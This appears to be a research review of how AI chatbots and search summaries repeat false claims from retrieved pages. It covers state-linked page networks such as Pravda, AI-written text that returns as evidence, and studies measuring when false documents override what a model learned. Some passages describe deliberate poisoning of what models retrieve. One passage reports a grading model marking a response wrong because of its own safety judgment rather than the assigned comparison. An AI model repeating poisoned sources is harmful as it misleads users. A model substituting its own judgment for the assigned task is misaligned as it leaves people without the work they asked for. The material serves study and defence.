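| Repeat a question after a fact check appears, while the Pravda pages stay online | False answers mostly continue | False answers become rare |
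| Remove the Pravda pages from the search results and ask again | False answers become rare | Other unreliable pages take their place |

Researchers could detect any influence the network had through training by questioning the same model with its search turned off. Determining what the network's operators intend would take evidence about the operators, such as instructions, budgets or payments, which none of these tests would provide.

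The limited evidence available is consistent with missing coverage playing a role. The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no Pravda links for one of NewsGuard's prompts, which asked whether President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social. In an informal retest described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed the same claim and linked to fact-checkers. The fact checks may have supplied the missing coverage, but neither source compares answers before and after they appeared or tracks how many Pravda pages were online. Wack's finding doesn't isolate the effect of missing coverage either, because he links inaccurate answers to both an abundance of questionable sources and a shortage of reliable ones.

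### AI-written text that returns as evidence

A language model can also write the false document. In 2025 Ray asked Perplexity for the latest news on SEO, and Perplexity described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google that rewarded "deeper expertise". No such update existed, and Google had not named its core updates for years. Perplexity cited blog posts from two SEO agencies, and Ray identified the posts as AI-generated. The answer was grounded in these posts, so it would have scored well on groundedness.

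Ray's theory is that one AI-generated article invents a detail, automated sites copy it, and AI search then cites the copies. When she wrote her article in 2026, ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode still described the update as real. While a genuine Google update was rolling out in March 2026, she found AI-generated articles that promised lists of winners and losers but named no sites. These cases come from one specialist's field, where many publishers have a commercial reason to produce articles quickly, and nobody has measured how common the cycle is elsewhere.

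In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) ran a controlled experiment on what happens to an existing error when AI-written articles become material for new ones. The experiment covered 12 facts, each with a false alternative. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington, DC, and the false version moved it to Houston. Four language models, from the GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families, each wrote short articles for a general audience over five rounds, with two articles per round.

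Each writer's input had 12 slots. In every round, six held accounts with the false claim, two held accounts with the correct one, and two held shared background material. The conditions differed in the remaining two slots, which from the third round on held the group's own two previous articles in one condition and more of the original source material in the other. The lengths and order of the documents matched across conditions. Each condition produced 96 articles in the final round, and a language model labelled their content.

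| Final-round articles (96 per condition) | Original sources only | AI-written articles returned |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| Endorsed the correct account | 25 | 22 |

Returning AI-written articles raised the share of articles containing the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points, while the share endorsing it fell by 8.3 points. Writers had turned assertions into reports of what other people claimed. In the Houston case, endorsements fell from two of eight articles to none, but the number that gave Houston as a possible location without rejecting it rose from six to eight. One article reported that "Most community posts place the event in Houston", so a system that later retrieves the article can still pick up the false city.

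The evidence is stronger for the increase in false claims than for the fall in endorsement. The 95% interval for the increase is 2.1 to 13.5 points, while the interval for endorsement runs from a fall of 22.9 points to a rise of 6.3, which includes zero. But one model, Kimi, accounts for six of the seven additional articles, and two of the other models had no increase. The interval for false claims reflects variation between facts, not between models, so it is little evidence that other models would behave like Kimi.

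The false claim also had the support of three-quarters of the continuing accounts from the start. The experiment is therefore evidence about how errors survive when most of the material is false, but not about how AI text spreads an error that most sources contradict. It also had no retriever to select the articles. Liu cites an earlier study, *Spiral of Silence*, in which researchers repeatedly added generated answers to a searchable collection and found that these answers could displace human-written documents in the rankings.

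In a further experiment, Liu replaced the false detail in earlier AI-written articles with a vague phrase and left everything else intact. For example, "Place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". This made little difference. The next article often still named Houston, because the original false accounts were still in the input. Over two runs on the 12 facts, 71 of 96 articles written from the unedited versions repeated a false claim without rejecting it, compared with 72 of 96 written from the edited versions.

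### How often public products repeat false claims

NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and Google's AI Overview in mid-July 2026. NewsGuard supplied its fact checks of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as whether an event had happened, and a leading question that assumed the false story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, and the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All seven products corrected that premise.

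The six chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened with a correct reply or challenged the false premise, analysed the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes complete failures and muddled answers that met only some of the conditions.

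Some muddled answers put the warning where few readers would find it. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published it; pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had circulated a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end.

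To compare chatbots with ordinary search, NPR counted only cases in which nothing challenged the false story. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Together, Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex failed more often than the chatbots did. The test was lenient towards both, because a search page passed if it had one sound link among several false ones, and a chatbot was not counted as a complete failure if it added a late caveat. The test did not measure which link a person would have opened.

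AI summaries on search pages did worse than either chatbots or ordinary results. They still debunked the false stories in a majority of cases overall, but with large differences between products:

| Search engine | How often a summary appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google | For all but three of the 30 questions | Debunked most of the time |
| DuckDuckGo | Between Google and Bing | Between Google and Bing |
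| Bing | For fewer than half of the questions | Failed to debunk most of the time |

Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 summaries, so a few different answers could change it considerably. The evidence on sources is also hard to interpret. Chatbots and summaries cited state-controlled or state-aligned media about as often as search engines listed them. Claude cited such media more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. These sources may have caused the failures, or Claude may have cited them because the failed questions had little reliable coverage.

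Google disputed the method. Its spokesperson, Davis Thompson, said many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism and added that it corrects answers that users flag. Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages people to review the sources. This does not address the problem, because a summary grounded in search results can still repeat a false page. Bing no longer produces a summary for the questions it failed, but that does not show how it would handle others.

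Anthropic said it designed Claude to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict, and Meta said it filters training data and uses safety training. OpenAI referred to its published rules for model behaviour, which call for evidence from reliable sources. Yandex and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, did not respond.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported more critical findings the same month. It asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about false claims and fake content circulating online, before and after it published its fact checks. It recorded 39 major errors in five months but didn't give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. OpenAI and Google objected that the charity had tested the models through the API, the interface for software developers.

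Many of the errors concerned images and videos. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real one from the Artemis II space mission. A model can make this kind of mistake by misreading the picture, without retrieving a false document. Other errors look more like misinformation in text, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash stated that the King had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concerns about the mayor's policies. The charity lists six mistakes that models made after its fact checks were published, and five of them repeated earlier mistakes. Publishing a correction therefore doesn't guarantee that models will answer correctly, though the list doesn't show whether they had retrieved the correction.

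### Why the rates depend on the questions

All these tests select questions on which someone has already spread a falsehood. This makes sense for finding weaknesses, but the resulting rates do not apply to AI search in general. A simple model shows how much the selection matters. Let v be the share of test questions that fall in data voids, a the rate of false answers to those questions, and b the rate for all others. The overall rate is

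rate = v · a + (1 − v) · b

Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in its answers to 40% of questions in data voids and 2% of other questions. If 80% of the test questions fall in voids, its overall rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 32%. If only 5% do, the same chatbot's overall rate is about 4%.

These invented rates resemble the 33% that NewsGuard found in March 2025 and the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found a month later, but data voids alone cannot explain that gap, because ten of the 13 prompts in the later study came from NewsGuard or concerned very specific claims. Differences in the chatbots tested and in scoring probably mattered too. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a claim with only a warning to be cautious. Alyukov and colleagues recorded whether an answer supported the claim, and they accuse NewsGuard of counting claims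 that chatbots had flagged as disinformation.

The age of a claim also affects the result. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its audits test claims in the month they are spreading, and that as corrections appear, models begin to cite them. A later retest can therefore find fewer errors without contradicting the original audit. This defence is reasonable for NewsGuard's regular audits but weak for the March 2025 audit, because some of the stories in it had circulated since 2022.

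The wording and language of a question can also affect the answer. A neutral question prompts the chatbot to check whether an event happened, but if the question assumes a false event is real, the chatbot has to correct that premise. NPR asked all its questions in English, but it cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more positively when researchers asked in Chinese. The same pattern appeared for other countries with little media freedom. Answers can also vary when the question is identical. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their prompts, Gemini switched between supporting and not supporting the false claim in 17% of comparisons, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots.

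Everyday questions produce a different set of errors. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, describes the research behind Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, the charity asked five chatbots the same 22 questions, including whether voters need identification. The chatbots usually answered correctly and did not repeat well-established misinformation. Their mistakes often involved old information or faulty calculations. On September 15, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. A page that was accurate when written can lead to such an answer.

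Google's objection that NPR's questions are rare is some reason not to apply the failure rate to all searches. The objection is weaker for people who have just seen a false story and want to check it, because they may ask questions much like NPR's. Nobody outside the companies that run the products knows how often they do. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would let researchers weight test questions by how often people ask them.

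## When a document contradicts what the model learned

A model given a false document in the prompt may still answer correctly. In the bridge example, the model learned in training that the Kellmere Bridge opened in 1932, but the local-history page gives 1937. The model may answer with either year, mention both, or give a third. Since 2021, researchers have measured how often each of these happens. In some experiments, models mostly gave the answer they had learned in training, while in others they gave the document's answer almost every time.

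### How to measure a knowledge conflict

A contradiction like this is called a knowledge conflict. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) uses a common classification of these conflicts into three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, a document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, two documents contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, so the model might answer 1932 to one wording of a question and 1935 to another.

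Context-memory conflicts are easy to create. The experimenter asks a question with no documents and records the closed-book answer, then supplies a document that gives a different answer and asks again. The second answer matches the closed-book answer, the document or neither. What a change of answer means depends on which source was right:

| Closed-book answer | Document | Answer with the document | Result |
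|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 (true) | 1937 (false) | 1937 | Harmful override |
| 1937 (false) | 1932 (true) | 1932 | Beneficial correction |
| 1935 (false) | 1937 (false) | 1937 | One error replaces another |

The model followed the document in all three rows. A study that reports only how often models do this can therefore mix harmful overrides with cases where the model was already wrong. To isolate the harmful overrides, the study has to count only the questions that the model answered correctly without documents.

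### The early disagreement

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. One passage about the First World War said that the United States had declared war on Germany. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought, and the model still answered Germany. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and summarised the results as a memorization ratio:

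M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that give the original name and p_s the share that give the substitute. The ratio excludes answers that give neither. If a model gives the original name 20% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 30%, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%.

The models were versions of T5, an older language model, that the researchers had further trained to answer questions from passages. A model trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. This happened most on familiar questions. For a model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on its training questions but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest model to at least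 50% for one with 11 billion parameters. Models trained with less relevant passages relied more on memory, presumably because they had learned that the passage often lacks the answer.

Longpre and colleagues regarded this as a defect, since a model that ignores its documents cannot use updated ones, but they noted that it would give some protection against crude misinformation. When they replaced a date or number with something absurd, such as a person's name, the models kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

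Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, objected that swapping a name makes a passage incoherent, because the rest of the text still fits the original name. They had a language model write fluent counter-evidence instead. One of their texts, reproduced by Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, claims that the capital of the Kingdom of France is Néma, a town in Mauritania, that the French government's website lists it as the capital, and that the royal palace is there. Jeripity Venkata (2026) reported in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that models followed such texts about 96% of the time when they had no other source.

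Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement to the quality of the evidence. That is probably part of the explanation, but the models had changed too. Much of what the T5 models had memorized came from training on the same kind of question. Kortukov and colleagues also mention a 2023 study that applied the name-swapping method to models of the GPT-3 family. Those models kept their original answers less often than T5 had, and the larger ones followed the passage more often, reversing the earlier trend. Incoherent passages alone can't explain these differences between the models.

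### Confidence and plausibility

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) examined when models follow documents, rather than whether they do. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with an excerpt that answered it. They then changed the answers in the excerpts by varying amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with alternatives that ranged from similar to comical.

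Models were less likely to accept a value the further it was from their own answer. They are therefore likely to repeat the kind of error that readers can easily miss. In one example, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, and the model answered 20 mg when it had no excerpt. It answered 45 mg when given an excerpt with that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the dose in the excerpt was 300 mg.

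The model also followed the excerpt less often when it was more confident in its closed-book answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the words of that answer. Across their six subject areas, the rate at which the model followed the excerpt fell by 1 to 4.5 points for each 10-point rise in that probability. Even the steepest trend, extended from no confidence to complete confidence, lowers the rate by only 45 points, so a model can be highly confident in a correct answer and still abandon it for the excerpt's.

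The two kinds of conflict produced very different results for different models:

| Model | Followed the document when only memory was right | Followed the document when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus accepted correct excerpts as readily as GPT-4o but accepted false ones about half as often. So a model can resist false documents without ignoring documents in general. The test somewhat favoured the models, because some of the false excerpts were absurd. All the models are from 2024 or earlier.

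### One contradicting sentence

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, tested newer models with a simpler document. He took 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and works, and divided them into three equal groups by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Most of the 450 were about films, books and other creative works. For each question he wrote one blunt false sentence. For example, Gus Trikonis directed the film *Supercock*, but the sentence was "The director of Supercock is David Nutter."

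In the first condition, the prompt consisted of the false sentence and the question. In the second, the conversation already included the model's closed-book answer as its earlier reply. The user then wrote that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked the question again. In a further test with 100 of the questions, the models received instructions about which source to use. One prompt contained an instruction to answer "based ONLY on the following document". The other contained a warning that the document might have errors and an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge.

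| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The percentages show how often each model gave the false answer. All five models gave it 100% of the time when told to use only the document. Changing the instruction lowered GPT-5.5's rate from 100% to 6% with the same false sentence in the document, the largest effect in the study. Wu and colleagues had seen the same tendency in GPT-4, which followed documents less when prompted to use "reasonable judgment". DeepSeek's 53.4% overstates its resistance, since about a quarter of its answers in that condition matched neither name.

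The effect of a fact's popularity depended on whether the model had already given its own answer. Given only the sentence, GPT-5.5 accepted the false answer for 99.3% of the least popular subjects and 98.7% of the most popular. When it had answered first, those figures were 94.6% and 71.0%. Claude, DeepSeek and Llama showed a similar drop, while Gemini's was small and did not pass every statistical check. (The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its table shows that this is the rate for obscure ones.) Popularity is a proxy for how often the fact appeared in the model's training data, which outsiders cannot observe.

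The sentence-alone condition is closer to a basic RAG system, which retrieves documents before the model answers. The second condition resembles a user disputing an answer. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence less often only when its earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation. When the user instead wrote "You said" and quoted the answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. The same wording lowered DeepSeek's rate to 80.2% and Llama's to 70.0%.

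Some of the false sentences were implausible, such as the claim that Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, was the father of US senator Rand Paul. Llama sometimes rejected such claims, which may partly explain its lower rate.

### When an instruction to ignore the document fails

When the contradiction came in a full passage, Sun and colleagues found that a warning in the prompt gave much weaker protection than the nearly complete defence that the 6% for GPT-5.5 suggests. To establish what each model believed, they asked each question in several wordings and kept only those the model answered consistently. Then they supplied passages and told the model to rely on its own knowledge. For example, if a model believed that boulders from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction would attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible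 one to a dance party.

GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The model also failed in the opposite direction when the task was to answer only from the passage, doing about 31 points worse with an implausible passage than with one that matched its original answer.

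These scores measure agreement with the model's beliefs rather than truth, because the source questions have more than one acceptable answer. That may make these beliefs easier to overturn than a belief about who directed a film. The models also chose from four options after writing an explanation, and the passages offered far more support than one blunt sentence. Telling a model to rely on its memory can clearly have a large effect, but a success rate measured on single sentences is a poor guide to how well the instruction will work on well-written pages.

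### RAG-Stress and the misleading rate

In October 2026, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, set out to measure harmful override directly. For each question they took a passage that supported the true answer and edited one assertion so that it supported a particular false answer of the same type. They call this false answer the foil. The misleading rate is

MR = |{q in K : the answer matches the foil and not the true answer}| / |K|

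where K is the set of questions that the model answered correctly with no documents. Suppose a model knows 800 of 1,000 answers. If the edited passages then lead it to give the foil for 160 of the 800, its misleading rate is 20%. An answer that mentions both the foil and the truth does not count, and neither does a third, unrelated answer.

The experiment used two instructions. The one called Strict told the model to use the documents as "the primary source of truth" and to answer even if they seemed mistaken. The one called Soft told it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts". The researchers tested 15 systems on three sets of general-knowledge questions. Seven were models available through an API, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four were search agents trained by reinforcement learning,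 that is, by trial and reward. Averaged over the systems in each group, the misleading rates were:

| Systems | Instruction | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API models | Soft | 9.8% | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| API models | Strict | 21.9% | 25.5% | 18.8% |
| Small open models | Soft | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.6% |
| Small open models | Strict | 37.0% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Search agents | Soft | 37.6% | 40.0% | 35.5% |
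| Search agents | Strict | 48.0% | 49.9% | 45.5% |

The Strict instruction raised the misleading rate for every system on every set. When the passages were correct, each group's accuracy on these questions differed by less than 2 points between the two instructions. On medical exam questions in English and Chinese, Strict raised accuracy with correct passages by 0.1 to 5.4 points, depending on the group and language, but API models' misleading rate again roughly doubled, from about 11% to 24%.

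The search agents' high rates may not reflect how they perform with live search, because Zhou and colleagues switched it off and gave every system the same fixed passages, so the agents could not look for a second source. The comparison also doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the agents differ from the other systems in more than their training. Each system also has its own set K, so a model may have a low rate simply because it had learned fewer, easier answers.

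Human reviewers checked 1,000 of the edited passages, and 88.1% met every criterion, such as fluency and real support for the foil. Excluding the passages that failed raised the average gap between the instructions from 12.3 to 12.8 points. The position of the false statement had a smaller effect. Under Strict, models adopted the foil more often when it appeared near the end of the passage than near the middle, and a follow-up with two models on 300 questions confirmed this.

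A separate audit tested whether trusting documents also corrects more of a model's errors, which might justify the extra harm. It used 500 TriviaQA questions and compressed versions of two small models. For questions a model had answered correctly without documents, the researchers measured how often a passage edited to contain a wrong answer made the model give that answer. For the remaining questions, they measured how often the correct passage led it to the right answer.

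| Model | Measure | Soft | Strict | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful override | 50.5% | 64.5% | +14.0 points (11.1 to 17.0) |
| Llama-3-8B | Beneficial correction | 72.4% | 70.4% | −2.1 points (−5.1 to 1.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful override | 54.2% | 63.8% | +9.7 points (6.8 to 12.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | Beneficial correction | 72.9% | 73.0% | +0.1 points (−1.5 to 1.8) |

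Strict clearly increased harmful override, but the audit did not establish a gain in beneficial correction. The intervals are consistent with a gain of 1 or 2 points but not a large one. A plausible reason is that the Soft instruction tells a model to prefer its own knowledge only where a document contradicts well-known facts, and this exception is unlikely to apply when the model lacks the answer. Subtracting one measure from the other would not give the net benefit, because they cover different questions and the net benefit also depends on how many of a system's documents are false.

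### Why one study finds 99% and another 8 to 25%

Commercial models accepted a false sentence almost every time in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, yet API models adopted the foil in only about 8 to 25% of cases in Zhou and colleagues'. The studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | *Three Regimes*, sentence alone | *RAG-Stress* |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA, HotpotQA, SearchQA |
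| Questions counted | All 450 | Only those answered correctly closed-book |
| False document | One blunt sentence | An edited passage in a list of documents |
| Instruction | None | Strict or Soft |
| Counted as following | The false name appears in the answer | The foil appears and the true answer does not |

The different denominators explain very little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 234 of the 450 questions correctly closed-book, and it accepted the false sentence for 446 of the 450. Even if all four of its refusals fell among those 234, it gave up 230 correct answers, or 98%. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives at least 97%.

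Both models accepted the sentence for 98.7% of the most popular subjects, so the obscurity of the questions doesn't fully explain the result either. Trivia questions may still concern facts that models have learned better than facts about the films and books in PopQA, but neither study measured this.

Instructions account for much of the gap under Soft. When Jeripity Venkata told models to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the false sentence 6 to 12% of the time, close to the API models' 8.5 to 12.2% under Soft. The Strict results are harder to explain. Models told to use only the document followed it every time in one study, while models told to treat documents as the primary source of truth followed them about a fifth to a quarter of the time in the other. "Primary source" is a weaker instruction than "only", but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

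The documents are a more likely explanation. An edited passage keeps other details that may still fit the true answer, and other passages in the prompt may also support the truth, whereas a lone sentence has no surrounding text to contradict it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, adding four related documents lowered GPT-4o's rate of following a false excerpt from 58.2% to 38.3%. The audit in *RAG-Stress* is consistent with this. Its accompanying passages came from other questions and contained neither answer, and Llama-3-8B's harmful override under Strict was 64.5%, compared with about 38% in the main experiment on the same dataset. The audit also used a compressed model and a different selection of questions, so the passages may not be the only cause.

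Differences in scoring may have widened the gap. *RAG-Stress* required a short answer and excluded any that gave both names. Jeripity Venkata searched for names in answers of any length, and he does not explain how he scored an answer that contained both. If a model wrote that the document lists David Nutter as director but that Gus Trikonis directed the film, the search could have counted it as following the document. The two studies also tested different models. Running the same models on the same questions, once with a lone sentence and once with an edited passage, would show how much of the difference comes from the documents.

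### When following the document is right

For some tasks the model should follow the document even if it is false. A person who asks for a summary of the local-history page wants to know that it gives 1937. The same applies to extracting figures from a contract, translating a letter, or grading whether an answer is grounded in a document. In grading, what the model learned in training can interfere. Sun and colleagues describe a test in which the passage said that most tooth pain can be treated at home, then recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible. The expected answer was "Yes", and the response under review agreed, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This was sound medical judgment, but the task was only to compare the response with the expected answer.

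When the user wants to know a fact about the world, the right source is the one more likely to be correct. Let d be the probability that the document is right and m the probability that the model's memory is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. If exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the document is

d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + m(1 − d)]

This probability is above one half whenever d is greater than m. If the model's memory is right 80% of the time, a medical guideline that is right 95% of the time would be right in about 83% of such conflicts. A page in a data void that is right 30% of the time would be right in about 10% of them.

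A model is usually right to follow a retrieved document when operators have chosen good sources or when the fact is newer than the training data. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 8.8% of questions about recent news correctly without documents and 97.1% with the correct excerpt. Kortukov and colleagues took questions that models had answered wrongly without documents and supplied a real passage containing the correct answer. One model, for example, had answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the passage said cholera. Across six datasets, the Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2% of cases. But the smallest Llama 2 model switched to the correct answer only 77% of the time on average, and most of its remaining errors were new wrong answers. Models were also more likely to keep their wrong answer if it appeared in the passage.

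The same willingness to give up a closed-book answer produced both these corrections and the harmful overrides in *RAG-Stress*. An operator who writes a single instruction to cover all documents has to decide in advance whether the documents or the model's memory will be right more often. It is reasonable to decide this once for a hospital's library of current guidelines. On the open web, the answer changes from page to page, and if the prompt omits a page's publisher and date, the model has little to judge the page by except whether its claim sounds plausible.

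## How context overrides memory inside the network

Behavioural tests record which answer a model gives when a document contradicts what it learned, but not how the network arrives at that answer. To study this, researchers switch off or amplify small parts of an open model and measure how the answer changes. Early experiments suggested that memory and context each raise the score of a different word, and the word with the higher score becomes the answer. Later experiments showed that the parts of the network also affect each other.

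### From tokens to scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the lists:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token being processed, a head gives a weight to that token and every earlier one, then adds information from them in proportion to the weights. In most current models, a token cannot draw on later text.

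A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which detects a pattern in that position's list of numbers and adds a particular set of numbers to the list in response. Researchers often describe these layers as where a model stores facts, since a pattern such as a person's name can trigger information about that person.

After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula converts them to probabilities:

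p(w) = e^s(w) / Σ e^s(v)

Here s(w) is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The final list is the sum of everything the layers added, so each logit is also roughly a sum of contributions. A researcher can therefore calculate how many points a single head adds to each answer.

### Recall and copying

In the bridge example, the model can take 1937 from the page in the prompt or recall 1932 from memory.

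The first is recall. At the words "Kellmere Bridge", early feed-forward layers add information the model associates with the bridge, which may include its opening year. In later layers, attention heads at the final position read the year from there and raise the score of 1932. Attention heads can hold facts too. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identified two heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that carry a country's name to the final position when the question is about its capital. One of them could turn some country names into capitals without relying on the earlier layers.

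The second route is copying. Attention heads at the final position find 1937 in the page and raise its score directly. This works even if the network has stored nothing about the bridge.

An invented example shows how the two routes compete. Each year is a single token, and no other token has a realistic chance. Without the page, 1932 scores 3 and 1937 scores 0. With the page, the copying heads add 4 points to 1937.

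| Situation | Score of 1932 | Score of 1937 | Probability of 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Page in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Page in the prompt, copying heads damped by 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.27 |

In the second row, the memory of 1932 is as strong as before, but the model will usually answer 1937. In the third row, a researcher has reduced the copying heads' contribution from 4 points to 2, and the correct answer is again the more likely one. If the model had learned the date more firmly and 1932 scored 6, the page would have raised the probability of 1937 to only 0.12. That would fit the earlier finding that models follow documents less often when confident in their closed-book answers.

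### Experiments on capital cities

In the first detailed experiments, reported in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired every country with every other country's capital, which made almost 63,000 prompts. They tested versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open research models.

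Researchers tested Pythia-1.4b with prompts that gave a different city from the capital the model had memorised. They calculated how much each of the model's 384 attention heads added to the scores of the two cities. They identified one "memory head" that raised the score of the memorised capital and one "in-context head" that raised the score of the city in the prompt, then multiplied the output of each of these two heads by a constant. Before any change, the model gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the memorised capital 43% of the time. When they multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, those figures became 86.2% and 4%.

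A negative multiplier reverses a head's contribution rather than just removing it. If a single head supplied all 3 points for 1932 in the bridge example, multiplying its output by −0.7 would turn them into −2.1. The result therefore shows that changing one head can control the answer, but not that the head's normal contribution determines it. Pushing the model towards memorised answers was also much harder. Amplifying the memory head raised their share only from 43% to about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough to restore a fact when feed-forward layers store much of it.

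The memory head's weights mainly promoted geographical words, and there was no sign that the head tracked truth in general. On CounterFact, a set of facts about many subjects, the same change made both memorised and in-context answers less common and invalid answers more common.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the two routes through GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, and GPT-J. They used only capital cities that the models knew. They first set the outputs of different parts of the network to zero. Removing early feed-forward layers changed the answer's probability considerably, while removing late ones had little effect. At the final position, the middle and later attention layers mattered most.

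Then they blocked the final position from attending to particular words. When the model answered with the memorised capital, blocking the false city in the prompt made that answer more probable, and blocking the country's name in the same sentence made it less probable. This is what one would expect from the two routes, since one copies the false city and the other uses the country's name to recall the capital.

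When a prompt contained two sentences, one giving the right capital and one a wrong capital, GPT-2 XL gave the right one 97.6% of the time. The blocking tests indicated that it was now copying the capital from the true sentence instead of recalling it. A correct document can therefore help in a way that memory can't, by giving the model a second answer to copy.

Jin and colleagues controlled which source a model used by ranking its attention heads by their effect on the answers from memory and from context, then setting the outputs of the unhelpful heads to zero. On capital cities, this raised the average use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7% across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Removing different heads raised the average use of context from 50.3% to 88.8%. Written instructions were far less reliable in these old models. Telling GPT-2 XL to rely on memory reduced its use of memory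 from 59.2% to 12.5%.

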